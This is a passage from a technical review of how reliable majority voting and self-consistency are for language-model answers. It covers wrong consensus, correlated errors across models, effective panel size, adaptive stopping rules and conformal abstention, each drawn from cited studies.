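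**Size of the model.** Bahuguna's models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Althoubi's had no more than 32 billion. Larger models don't seem to solve the problem, since Taubenfeld and colleagues saw no clear improvement up to 123 billion parameters. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that confidence separated right chains from wrong ones well in the small Gemma 4-E4B and badly in the larger gpt-oss-20b, so the model family may matter more than size. Larger models also still make shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers to a GPQA Diamond question agreed, compared with 50% for the much smaller gpt-4.1-nano.

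## How often agreement is wrong, within one model and across several

The 48% error rate for gpt-4.1 comes from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, in which Ding tests whether agreement between samples is a good sign that an answer is correct. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of gpt-4.1. Each person wrote their own prompts, sampled 50 answers to each GPQA Diamond or AIME question, and ran two models or two kinds of prompt on the same questions. Their questions overlapped, so an average of 2.5 people sampled the same model on the same question.

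### How much agreement reveals

In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, answers with higher agreement were right more often. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 and was lowest for the largest model, gpt-4.1, on GPQA Diamond. The table gives error rates for the majority answer on that benchmark.

| Model and prompt | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Error rate, all questions | Error rate, at least 80% agreement |
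|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

For gpt-4.1, the error rate is barely lower when agreement is high, falling from 52% to 48%. Its average agreement is 89%, so most of its wrong answers have about as much agreement as its right ones. It was also no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini on these questions.

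An audit like this can show how often high agreement and wrong answers occur together, but not why gpt-4.1 is so consistent. Ding suggests, but did not test, that training after the initial text-prediction stage concentrates a model's answers without making them more accurate. The comparison of prompts is closer to an experiment, because the same person ran both versions on the same questions. Asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step raised its single-sample accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 6.7 points.

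Nobody recorded which version of each model answered, and providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Ding therefore reran part of the comparison in May 2026 with dated versions, on 48 GPQA Diamond questions with 20 samples each. Samples from gpt-4.1 again agreed with each other more than samples from gpt-4.1-mini did (89% against 82%), and the majority answer was correct on 48% of questions for both models. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well for the larger model.

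The confident errors recurred when different people sampled the same questions, so sampling noise does not explain them. On 28% of the GPQA Diamond questions put to gpt-4.1, everyone who sampled the question got at least 80% agreement, yet at most 30% of the answers were right.

Some of the agreement comes from the order of the answer options. Ding asked two models the 48 questions with the options in the original order and in two shuffled orders, taking 50 samples each time. gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15 or 16% of the time, whatever its content, compared with the 25% expected if they chose each letter equally often. Shuffling also lowered gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, although the intervals overlap because there are so few questions.

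Ding then asked three of Anthropic's Claude models the same 48 questions, ten times each. The most capable, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. This check was exploratory because Ding couldn't set the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning.

The Claude models also tended to make the same mistakes as gpt-4.1. On the 15 of 46 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-4.1 both missed, they chose the same wrong option ten times (67%). Their usual preferences for particular letters would alone produce a match 31% of the time. Sonnet matched gpt-4.1 on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, and Opus on 6 of 12, which is too few to rule out chance. There were six questions that all four models missed. On one of these, the official answer is B and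 every model answered D, so the answer key may be wrong.

### Errors repeated in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing and are wrong. A higher temperature would presumably produce fewer such errors.

In tests of nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on short-answer science and trivia questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, did not become rarer and sometimes became slightly more common. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them cannot be detected by any method that looks for disagreement among its samples.

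Confidence signals also detect these errors poorly. The table gives the range of AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones, across four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings across ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), the model's own rating | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
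| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The first signal necessarily fails because the samples all agree. The others keep some information, so a system could use them to flag doubtful answers, but not to choose a better one.

A second model helps detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to another model, trained a classifier on that model's internal state, and combined the new classifier's score with the original classifier's. The AUROC on self-consistent errors rose in all eight cases, to between 0.81 and 0.93. They tried this because the errors seemed specific to each model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

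That figure understates how often the two models are wrong together, because it requires all of Llama's answers to agree. If Llama gave the shared wrong answer 14 times out of 16, the case would not count, even though the majority vote would be wrong. This may partly explain why Ding found much more overlap between gpt-4.1 and Claude, though the questions there were also harder and had only four options.

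### Agreement that independent samples would produce anyway

A model that gives the same wrong option in 70% of its samples will reach a wrong consensus on that question even though the samples are independent.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement in Ding's data this accounts for:

1. They took a run, meaning one person's 50 samples for a question, in which the most common answer was wrong.
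2. They used the other runs on that question to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one.
3. They simulated runs of 50 independent answers with those frequencies and kept the ones in which a wrong answer won.
4. They divided the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average agreement in the real ones.

A result of 100% means that a fixed preference for certain answers, plus independent sampling, is enough to produce the agreement. The researchers repeated the procedure on five open-weight models, which they sampled themselves with one fixed prompt.

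| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 family, from Ding's data | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Five open-weight models, one fixed prompt | 100–101% | 101–106% |

The results slightly above 100% arise because the researchers estimated the preferences from few runs, and they reproduced the excess in a simulation. A cruder baseline that spreads wrong answers evenly over the options reproduces only 34 to 55% of the agreement in the gpt-4.1 data. Wrong consensus therefore depends on each question having a particular wrong answer that runs tend to choose.

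The near-perfect match for the open-weight models is expected in theory, because samples from a fixed model and prompt are independent draws. The reason gpt-4.1 falls short is less clear. Every gpt-4.1 run came from Ding's course, where each person wrote a different prompt, while every open-weight run came from the fixed setup, so this design can't separate the effect of the model family from the effect of how people sampled it. Different prompts are a plausible cause, because a preference estimated from one person's prompt may not carry over to another's. When the simulation let preferences vary between runs, it produced more agreement on AIME than the real data contain.

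They also found, consistent with this explanation, that gpt-4.1-mini's winning answer changed between paired runs on 40% of GPQA Diamond questions and 82% of AIME questions. On GPQA Diamond, it changed in 17% of cases even when agreement was at least 98%. Samples from several prompts could reveal this instability, but more samples from one prompt would not.

### Agreement under rephrased questions

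A system could also change the question and check whether the answer stays the same. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports a test of this with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions from four sets. Three sets contained multiple-choice questions for professional exams, and the fourth asked for calculations from financial tables. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating, or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind.

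They scored consistency from 0 to 1 over the original answer and the three variants, and counted 0.8 or more as high. On multiple-choice questions, one different answer out of four lowers the score to 0.59, so a high score requires all four to agree.

| | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

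Consistency is much more informative here than agreement was for gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, but there were so few of them that 60% of errors were in the consistent group. Accepting only consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

In 77.7% of the consistent errors, every variant produced the same wrong answer. The share was 100% when the researchers reordered, relabelled or reworded the options, and 68.5% when they paraphrased the question. Shuffling options would therefore not have exposed these errors, although it did change many of gpt-4.1-mini's answers in Ding's test. Oddly, none of the 67 consistent errors that occurred when the researchers added irrelevant text had identical answers, even though these cases scored at least 0.8.

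The same question appears once for each kind of change and each setup, so the 23,170 cases are far from independent and the study's significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The design does show how many errors a consistency filter would let through on questions like these. The two models also tended to fail together. Both were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 cases they had in common, which the researchers compare with the 45 joint errors expected if the models failed independently. But the 45 seems to include errors of every kind, and both models were wrong on 282 cases, so a like-for-like ratio would be about 6 rather than the reported 3.5. Hard questions would produce some of this overlap even if the models shared no misconceptions.

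### Two models and one error

How much a second model helps depends on how accurate it is and on how strongly its errors correlate with the first model's. Suppose two models judge the same false claims, and they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

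If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used two kinds of classifier to read each model's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activity. With the first, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Pairs from different families still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With the second classifier,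 pairs from different families accepted the same false claim slightly more often than pairs from one family (8.9% against 8.4%), although their errors were again less correlated. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but whether they come from the same family is a poor guide to choosing them.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are then consistent.

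### How many votes a panel is worth

For a panel of k models, there is a simple measure of how much correlation costs. The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out in 1965 how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is worth. Applied to votes, with φ̄ as the average correlation between the errors of two voters, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

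If the errors are uncorrelated, nine voters are worth nine votes, and if they always coincide, nine voters are worth one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

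Five such judges are worth about 1.95 independent votes, and a hundred would be worth 2.52. The number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges are added. If the correlation fell to 0.20, nine judges would be worth 3.5 votes.

Nine judges labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The most common label among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong.

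On two similar datasets, the panel scored lower than the best judge, with 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. Weighting judges by their accuracy, an approach similar to the log-odds weights, raised the first result from 72.0% to 72.2%. No stable method of combining the votes closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset. Finding the best judge and computing the accuracy weights both require an answer key, but the weighted panel still did not beat that judge on the two similar datasets.

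Mixing providers lowered the error correlation between judges only slightly, from about 0.44 within a model family to 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Similarly, Althoubi found with the collision index that reasoning made a single model's wrong answers more alike.

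Part of the correlation may come from the answer key, because people disagree on many of these sentence pairs and a judge that picks a defensible minority reading is marked wrong. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

These numbers do not apply directly to sampled reasoning chains. Kohli's judges each gave one short label at a temperature of zero, and the correlation is between different models' errors on the same items. Errors in chains from one model are correlated only because the model's accuracy varies from question to question. In the earlier example of a model that is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half, the correlation is 0.30, so even an unlimited number of chains would be equivalent to only 3.4 independent votes. Three independent votes at 70% accuracy would be right 78% of the time,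 but a very large vote in that example is right only 50% of the time. The effective number of votes measures redundancy, so it does not show when the vote is converging on wrong answers.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On questions that some models missed, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

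The researchers attribute the vote's shortfall to these shared errors, but unequal ability probably contributed too. Individual accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged 74.6%, but every model had one vote. Weak voters can outvote strong ones even if their errors are independent, as in Shapley and Grofman's group of five. The majority vote still scored about ten points above the average model and beat 11 of the 15. This experiment also differs from a vote over sampled reasoning chains because each model gave one answer at temperature zero and the questions mostly test legal knowledge.

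At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the researchers conclude from this that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) calculates a ceiling on the accuracy of any vote or choice between models from the share of questions that every model gets wrong. On MATH-500, all 17 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote or choice between them could score above 94.8%. On 130 GPQA Diamond questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly, which is not surprising with four options. The ceiling can't be calculated from correlations between pairs of models, because the same correlations can occur with different numbers of questions that every model gets wrong.

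The make-up of a panel can also create a majority for a wrong answer. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about pictures, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family. A vote weighted by calibrated confidence scored 86.70%, against 86.29% for the best model. On 2.5% of the questions the best model was right and the majority wrong, partly because related models repeated each other's errors. Giving each family one vote would limit this, but Kohli's panel suggests that the votes still would not be independent, since keeping only the best judge from each of its seven families left 1.93 effective votes.

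### When mixing models or choosing between them helped

Mixing models can help when they are chosen for how differently they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. In majority votes, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine. The gains were small on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the diverse groups gave 0.7 more correct answers and 0.2 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because 5.5 more questions ended without a majority. This can be worthwhile when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

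Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how the variety of answers grows as a team of models gets larger. Thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B that read each other's answers to arithmetic problems gave about 1.8 effective answers, compared with about 6 when the copies reconsidered only their own answers. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing different models kept the team's effective size from hitting a fixed ceiling. More variety does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, though, and their formula for estimating accuracy from variety was off by up to 7 points for mixed teams.

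A system can also choose one model's answer instead of counting votes, but agreement is a risky basis for this choice. When Ding simulated sending questions with low agreement to a larger model, the best accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 36%, compared with 40% when gpt-4.1-mini answered every question. The larger model was no more accurate on the questions sent to it.

Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, had better results with a confidence score that every model contributes to. One model's probabilities aren't comparable with another's, so each of the N models scores every answer. The score of answer Yⱼ, which has T tokens, is the average log-probability per token over all the models:

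$$\text{Score}(Y_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T}\log P_i(Y_j \mid \text{question})$$

The system returns the majority answer when there is a clear majority. Otherwise, it returns the answer with the highest score.

They tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. On ARC, a set of school science questions, combining one answer from each model scored 83.9% with random tie-breaking and 89.0% with the new score. Three answers from Qwen, the strongest model, scored 86.0%, so for the same number of answers the mixture was better only with the new score.

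On GSM8K, nine answers from Qwen alone reached 82.6% accuracy, while three from each model reached 77.2% even with the new score. The mixture did better than Qwen alone, at 84.9%, only when the models read each other's answers over three rounds of debate. Agrawal and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks as the number of answers grows, because ties and split votes become rarer.

Applying a score only to split votes relies on the assumption that different models rarely choose the same wrong answer. On the Colombian law questions, the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, and this approach would not correct an error that most of the panel shares.

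## Deciding when to stop sampling and when to withhold an answer

A confidence signal that is too weak to choose between answers can still help a system decide whether to sample another chain, stop, or decline to answer. These decisions depend mostly on telling easy questions from hard ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that token confidence is better at this than at telling right chains from wrong ones for the same question.

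### Stopping when the lead looks safe

In Adaptive-Consistency, the method of Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, the system samples one chain at a time and checks after each whether the leading answer is likely to keep its lead. The main version looks only at the votes for the two most common answers, v₁ and v₂. If the model's preference between them could have been anything beforehand, the probability that the leader really is the model's preferred answer is

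$$P = 1 - I_{1/2}(v_1+1,\; v_2+1)$$

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function. This equals the chance of getting at most v₁ heads in v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. Sampling ends when P exceeds 0.95 or the budget runs out. The table shows how many chains the leader needs.

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Total chains | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.969 |
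| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.954 |

The rule stops soonest when the chains all agree, whether or not they are right, so it draws the fewest chains on questions where a model is most consistently wrong. On the car wash question, where 92% of runs wrongly recommended walking, the first four chains all choose walking 72% of the time (0.92⁴), so the rule usually stops at its minimum with the wrong answer and P = 0.969. If 60% of chains are right and the rest share one wrong answer, the first four agree only 16% of the time, and the rule usually keeps sampling.

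A full vote over 40 chains would also have recommended walking, so stopping early does not change the answer, but it hides disagreement that could serve as a warning. About 5% of runs chose driving, so 40 chains would include at least one such run 87% of the time, while a vote that stops after four chains all choose walking includes none.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 reasoning and programming tasks. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it used an average of 10 chains per question instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. With Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, it used an average of 21.7 chains.

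*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simpler method, early-stopping self-consistency, which samples chains in groups of five or eight and stops when every chain in a group gives the same answer. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, it used 8 chains on average and matched the 89.29% accuracy of a 40-chain vote. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MATH, where accuracy was under 8%, the chains agreed so rarely that the method used an average of 62.5 of the 64 allowed.

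Li and colleagues calculate that a group of eight chains leads to a different answer from an unlimited vote at most 0.2% of the time. Their calculation relies on an approximation. Any answer other than the model's most likely one has a probability of at most one half, so eight chains in a row can all give it with probability up to (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, and each new group adds another chance of this happening. Both figures are small, but they measure only how often the short vote differs from the long one, and both votes can be wrong. The method rests on the conjecture that right answers cluster while wrong ones scatter. Althoubi's results contradict this for many of the errors that reasoning models make.

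### Stopping sooner when chains are confident

Counting rules treat every chain alike. ReASC, from Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, lets a confident chain count for more. It scores each chain by its least confident stretches, much as DeepConf does, and expresses the score as z, the number of standard deviations above or below average. The chain then adds this amount to its answer's total:

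$$\max\left(1,\; e^{0.7z}\right)$$

The totals replace v₁ and v₂ in the formula for P. Each chain adds at least one, so when the chains are unanimous, weighting can make sampling stop earlier but never later. Three agreeing chains are enough if each is 0.2 standard deviations above average, whereas plain counting needs four. When chains share a confident error, this rule also stops sampling earlier and returns the wrong answer.

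ReASC can also stop after the first chain and return its answer if the chain's confidence is high enough. Setting this threshold requires 128 questions with known answers. A version that needs no labels instead fits two bell curves to the confidences and assumes that the curve centred on higher confidence represents correct chains.

When calibrated with labelled data, the gate accepted 49 to 61% of GSM8K questions across the four models that Kim and colleagues list, and 91 to 99% of the accepted answers were right. On MATH-500 it accepted 7 to 38% of questions, and 86 to 97% of the accepted answers were right. The 86% was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and was below the 90% target used in calibration. Kim and colleagues don't report the gate's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, where confident errors are more common.

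Much of ReASC's reduction in computation comes from adaptive counting. On GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, ReASC used 71% less computation than a vote over 16 chains, and Adaptive-Consistency alone used 62.5% less. Their accuracies were 92.04% and 92.12%, respectively.

### Discounting chains that repeat each other

Ten chains that make the same argument in different words are weaker evidence than ten different arguments. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, use this idea to train a model to be less confident in repetitive answers:

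1. The model writes several chains for a question and rates the chance that each is right.
2. The system groups the chains by final answer and takes the highest-rated chain in each group as its representative.
3. The model compares every other chain in the group with the representative. The system counts the number of distinct chains, D, in a group of size n.
4. The system adds up the group's ratings and multiplies the total by (D/n)^0.1.
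5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give confidence ratings in line with the reduced totals.

The discount is mild. Ten chains that repeat one argument keep 79% of their total, and 64 keep 66%. If all the chains had equal ratings, eight different ones would outweigh ten copies, but six would not. The method also can't help when a model reaches the same wrong answer through several different arguments.

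To answer, the trained model samples chains one at a time and adds up their weighted votes. It stops once the same answer has led for ten steps in a row and has either 60% of the total weight or three times the runner-up's weight. A squashing function keeps the largest weight below 1.5 times the smallest, so the stopping rule depends mainly on how many chains give each answer.

With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the method used 13.9 chains on average and matched the 94.6% accuracy of a 64-chain vote. Adaptive-Consistency scored 94.2% with 11.4 chains from the same trained model. The requirement to lead for ten steps mattered much more than the discount. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ARC, removing that requirement cut the average number of chains from 18.8 to 4.7 and accuracy from 67.8% to 65.0%. Removing the discount lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

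Shi and colleagues warn that the method may stop too early on ambiguous questions, and that confident agreement on a wrong answer could be hard to detect in safety-critical uses. They observed no such failure in their tests.

### Deciding from the first chain whether to sample more

A separate model can also use the first chain to assess whether a vote is worth the extra computation. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this for multiple-choice questions in *Learning When to Sample*. After each sentence of a finished chain, their system records the probability the language model assigns to each option. It also records other numbers, such as token entropy, and properties of the text, such as hedging words, for a total of 32 features per sentence. A small neural network uses the sequence of features to estimate the probability that the final answer is right. If the estimate clears a threshold,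 the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it samples more chains, up to ten, and stops when enough of them agree.

The researchers trained one such network for each of five open models, using only MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. They then tested it on MedQA and three other benchmarks, using 500 labelled questions from each to set the threshold. Compared with always voting over ten chains, the method used 71.7% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.41 points. Compared with a vote that stops when its chains agree, which is a fairer baseline, it used 36.6% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by 0.31 points.

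The thresholds for gpt-oss-20b ranged from 0.20 on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, to 0.80 on MMLU. An answer with an estimated 25% chance of being right would pass on MathQA. Either the network's estimates are too low for mathematics, or sampling more chains rarely corrects an answer. Either way, users can't treat the network's score as a probability on a new task, and someone has to label questions before using it.

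The text features did nearly as well as the numeric ones. With either set alone, average accuracy for gpt-oss-20b was 81.8%, at 911 tokens per question with text features and 884 with numeric ones. Using both gave 82.0% at 805 tokens. The full method needs the model's internal probabilities, but this result suggests that a version based only on the written chain might also work. Xiong and colleagues leave that to future work.

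Bahuguna's agreement gate failed on GPQA Diamond, which shows that these savings depend on the signal. A gate can safely skip the vote on a question only if the vote would not have corrected a wrong answer.

### Why a stable answer is a poor reason to stop one chain

A system can also save tokens by stopping a single chain early. Usually, the system asks the model for its current answer at regular intervals and stops when several answers in a row match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule, varying how many answers must match, how often to ask, and how early the chain may stop. They fixed the rules and pass marks in advance, then replayed every rule on the same finished chains from two reasoning models and three mathematics benchmarks. The pass marks allowed a rule to lose more accuracy if it saved more tokens.

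| Standard | Largest accuracy loss | Smallest token saving |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% |

No rule met any of the three standards on the questions set aside for choosing a rule. Only 40 rules kept the loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. On the training questions, 478 rules had met at least one standard, so a study that used a single set of questions could easily have reported success.

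The early answers are often placeholders. When the researchers cut a chain in its first tenth and prompted for an answer with two different wordings, the answers differed 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. In one MATH-500 problem, the model gave 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

Stopping on these answers usually does harm. A rule that required twelve matching answers stopped 216 times on an answer that the chain later abandoned. In 155 of these cases, the chain would have gone on to the right answer. In 16, the early answer was right and the chain would have ended on a wrong one. In the remaining 45, both answers were wrong.

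These findings are compatible with the evidence from Scalena and colleagues that answers often settle long before a chain ends. That evidence comes from finished chains, where it is clear which answer lasted. A system that has to decide while the model is still writing can't determine whether an answer will last.

Repeated readings of one chain are also much weaker evidence than separate chains. Each reading covers the same text as the previous one plus a little more, so an error in the third line affects every later reading. Suppose 40% of a model's chains go wrong on a two-answer question. Four separately sampled chains are all wrong 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). If each chain gives the same answer at every reading, four readings of one chain are all wrong 40% of the time. Mo and colleagues argue this from the structure of the method and did not test it by varying how independent the readings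 are.

DEER, an existing method, passed all three standards. It prompts the model for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. The conservative version saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy. When the researchers varied where the system checks the chain and what it measures, switching from agreement to confidence accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. Confidence is poor at choosing between finished chains, but it is useful here because the system only has to detect whether one chain has settled on an answer. If that answer is wrong, DEER returns it sooner.

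### Declining to answer

All the methods so far end with an answer. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, add the option of not answering and set a limit on how often the system may answer wrongly. They call the method conformal aggregation, after conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use questions with known answers to control error rates. It works as follows:

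1. The model writes 16 chains for each of 200 questions with known answers.
2. A scorer rates every chain. The scorer can be a reward model, which is trained to rate responses, or another language model acting as a judge, or the average token log-probability.
3. The system takes a weighted vote and records the winning answer's share of the total weight, ν.
4. Someone chooses the largest acceptable rate of wrong answers, α.
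5. The system finds the lowest threshold λ at which the share of the n calibration questions that it would answer wrongly is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

6. For a new question, it returns the winning answer if ν is greater than λ and otherwise declines.

With α = 0.10 and 200 questions, the limit in step 5 is 0.0955, which allows 19 wrong answers. The limit is slightly below 0.10 because the calibration questions are only a sample.

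The guarantee is that the system answers a new question incorrectly with probability at most α. It holds for any scorer, even a useless one, because a system can always meet the limit by declining more often. The guarantee is an average over questions and calibration samples, so it doesn't show how reliable any particular answer is. It counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. If a system declines half the questions and α is 0.10, up to 20% of the answers it gives can be wrong.

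The required assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new question and the calibration questions could have come in any order, as if drawn from the same pool. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on an easier benchmark and tested on a harder one, two of the models had error rates several times the target. Recalibrating with 25 labelled questions from the harder benchmark restored control of the error rate, but the system answered fewer questions.

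The next table gives results with a reward model as the scorer. R1-Qwen-1.5B is a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and MATH-Hard contains the most difficult MATH problems.

| Test and model | Majority vote, all questions | α = 0.10: accuracy when answering | α = 0.10: share answered | α = 0.05: accuracy when answering | α = 0.05: share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 83.2% | 55% | 90.2% | 45% |
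| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.3% | 87.2% | 75% | 92.3% | 63% |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 82.3% | 90.1% | 95% | 94.9% | 80% |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 88.0% | 89.0% | 96% | 93.5% | 77% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 89.2% | 90.7% | 96% | 94.6% | 86% |

Most of the accuracy gains come from declining to answer. The exception is GSM8K with R1-Qwen-1.5B, where the weights alone raised accuracy from 82.3% to 87.4%. In the other four rows, the weights changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points. On MATH-Hard, a plain majority vote with the same calibration reached 84.4% accuracy on 50% of the questions, so the weights mainly let the system answer a few more of them.

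How much declining helps depends on whether wrong answers have a lower vote share than right ones. If the vote is right with probability p, and the threshold lets through a share S₁ of right answers and S₂ of wrong ones, the accuracy of the answers given is

$$\frac{p\,S_1}{p\,S_1 + (1-p)\,S_2}$$

The figures for MATH-Hard at α = 0.10 imply that the threshold let through about 86% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the two shares were equal, declining to answer would not improve accuracy. That is close to what happened with gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond in Ding's data, where answers with high agreement were wrong almost as often as the rest. Wrong answers also had nearly as much support as right ones on HotpotQA, which tests reading across several documents. A majority vote with Qwen3-8B was right 70.8% of the time on that dataset, but the calibrated majority vote at α = 0.05 declined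 every question.

No threshold can remove a unanimous wrong answer, because its share is 1 whatever the weights. On 1,300 MATH questions, Qwen3-14B gave 35 unanimous answers that were graded wrong, and at α = 0.02 the system declined every question in 90% of the trials. At least 24 of the 35 were correct answers that the grading program rejected, for example because the model wrote −1/4 and the key had −0.25. True shared errors were therefore rare on this benchmark, and anyone using such a strict limit would first have to fix the grading.

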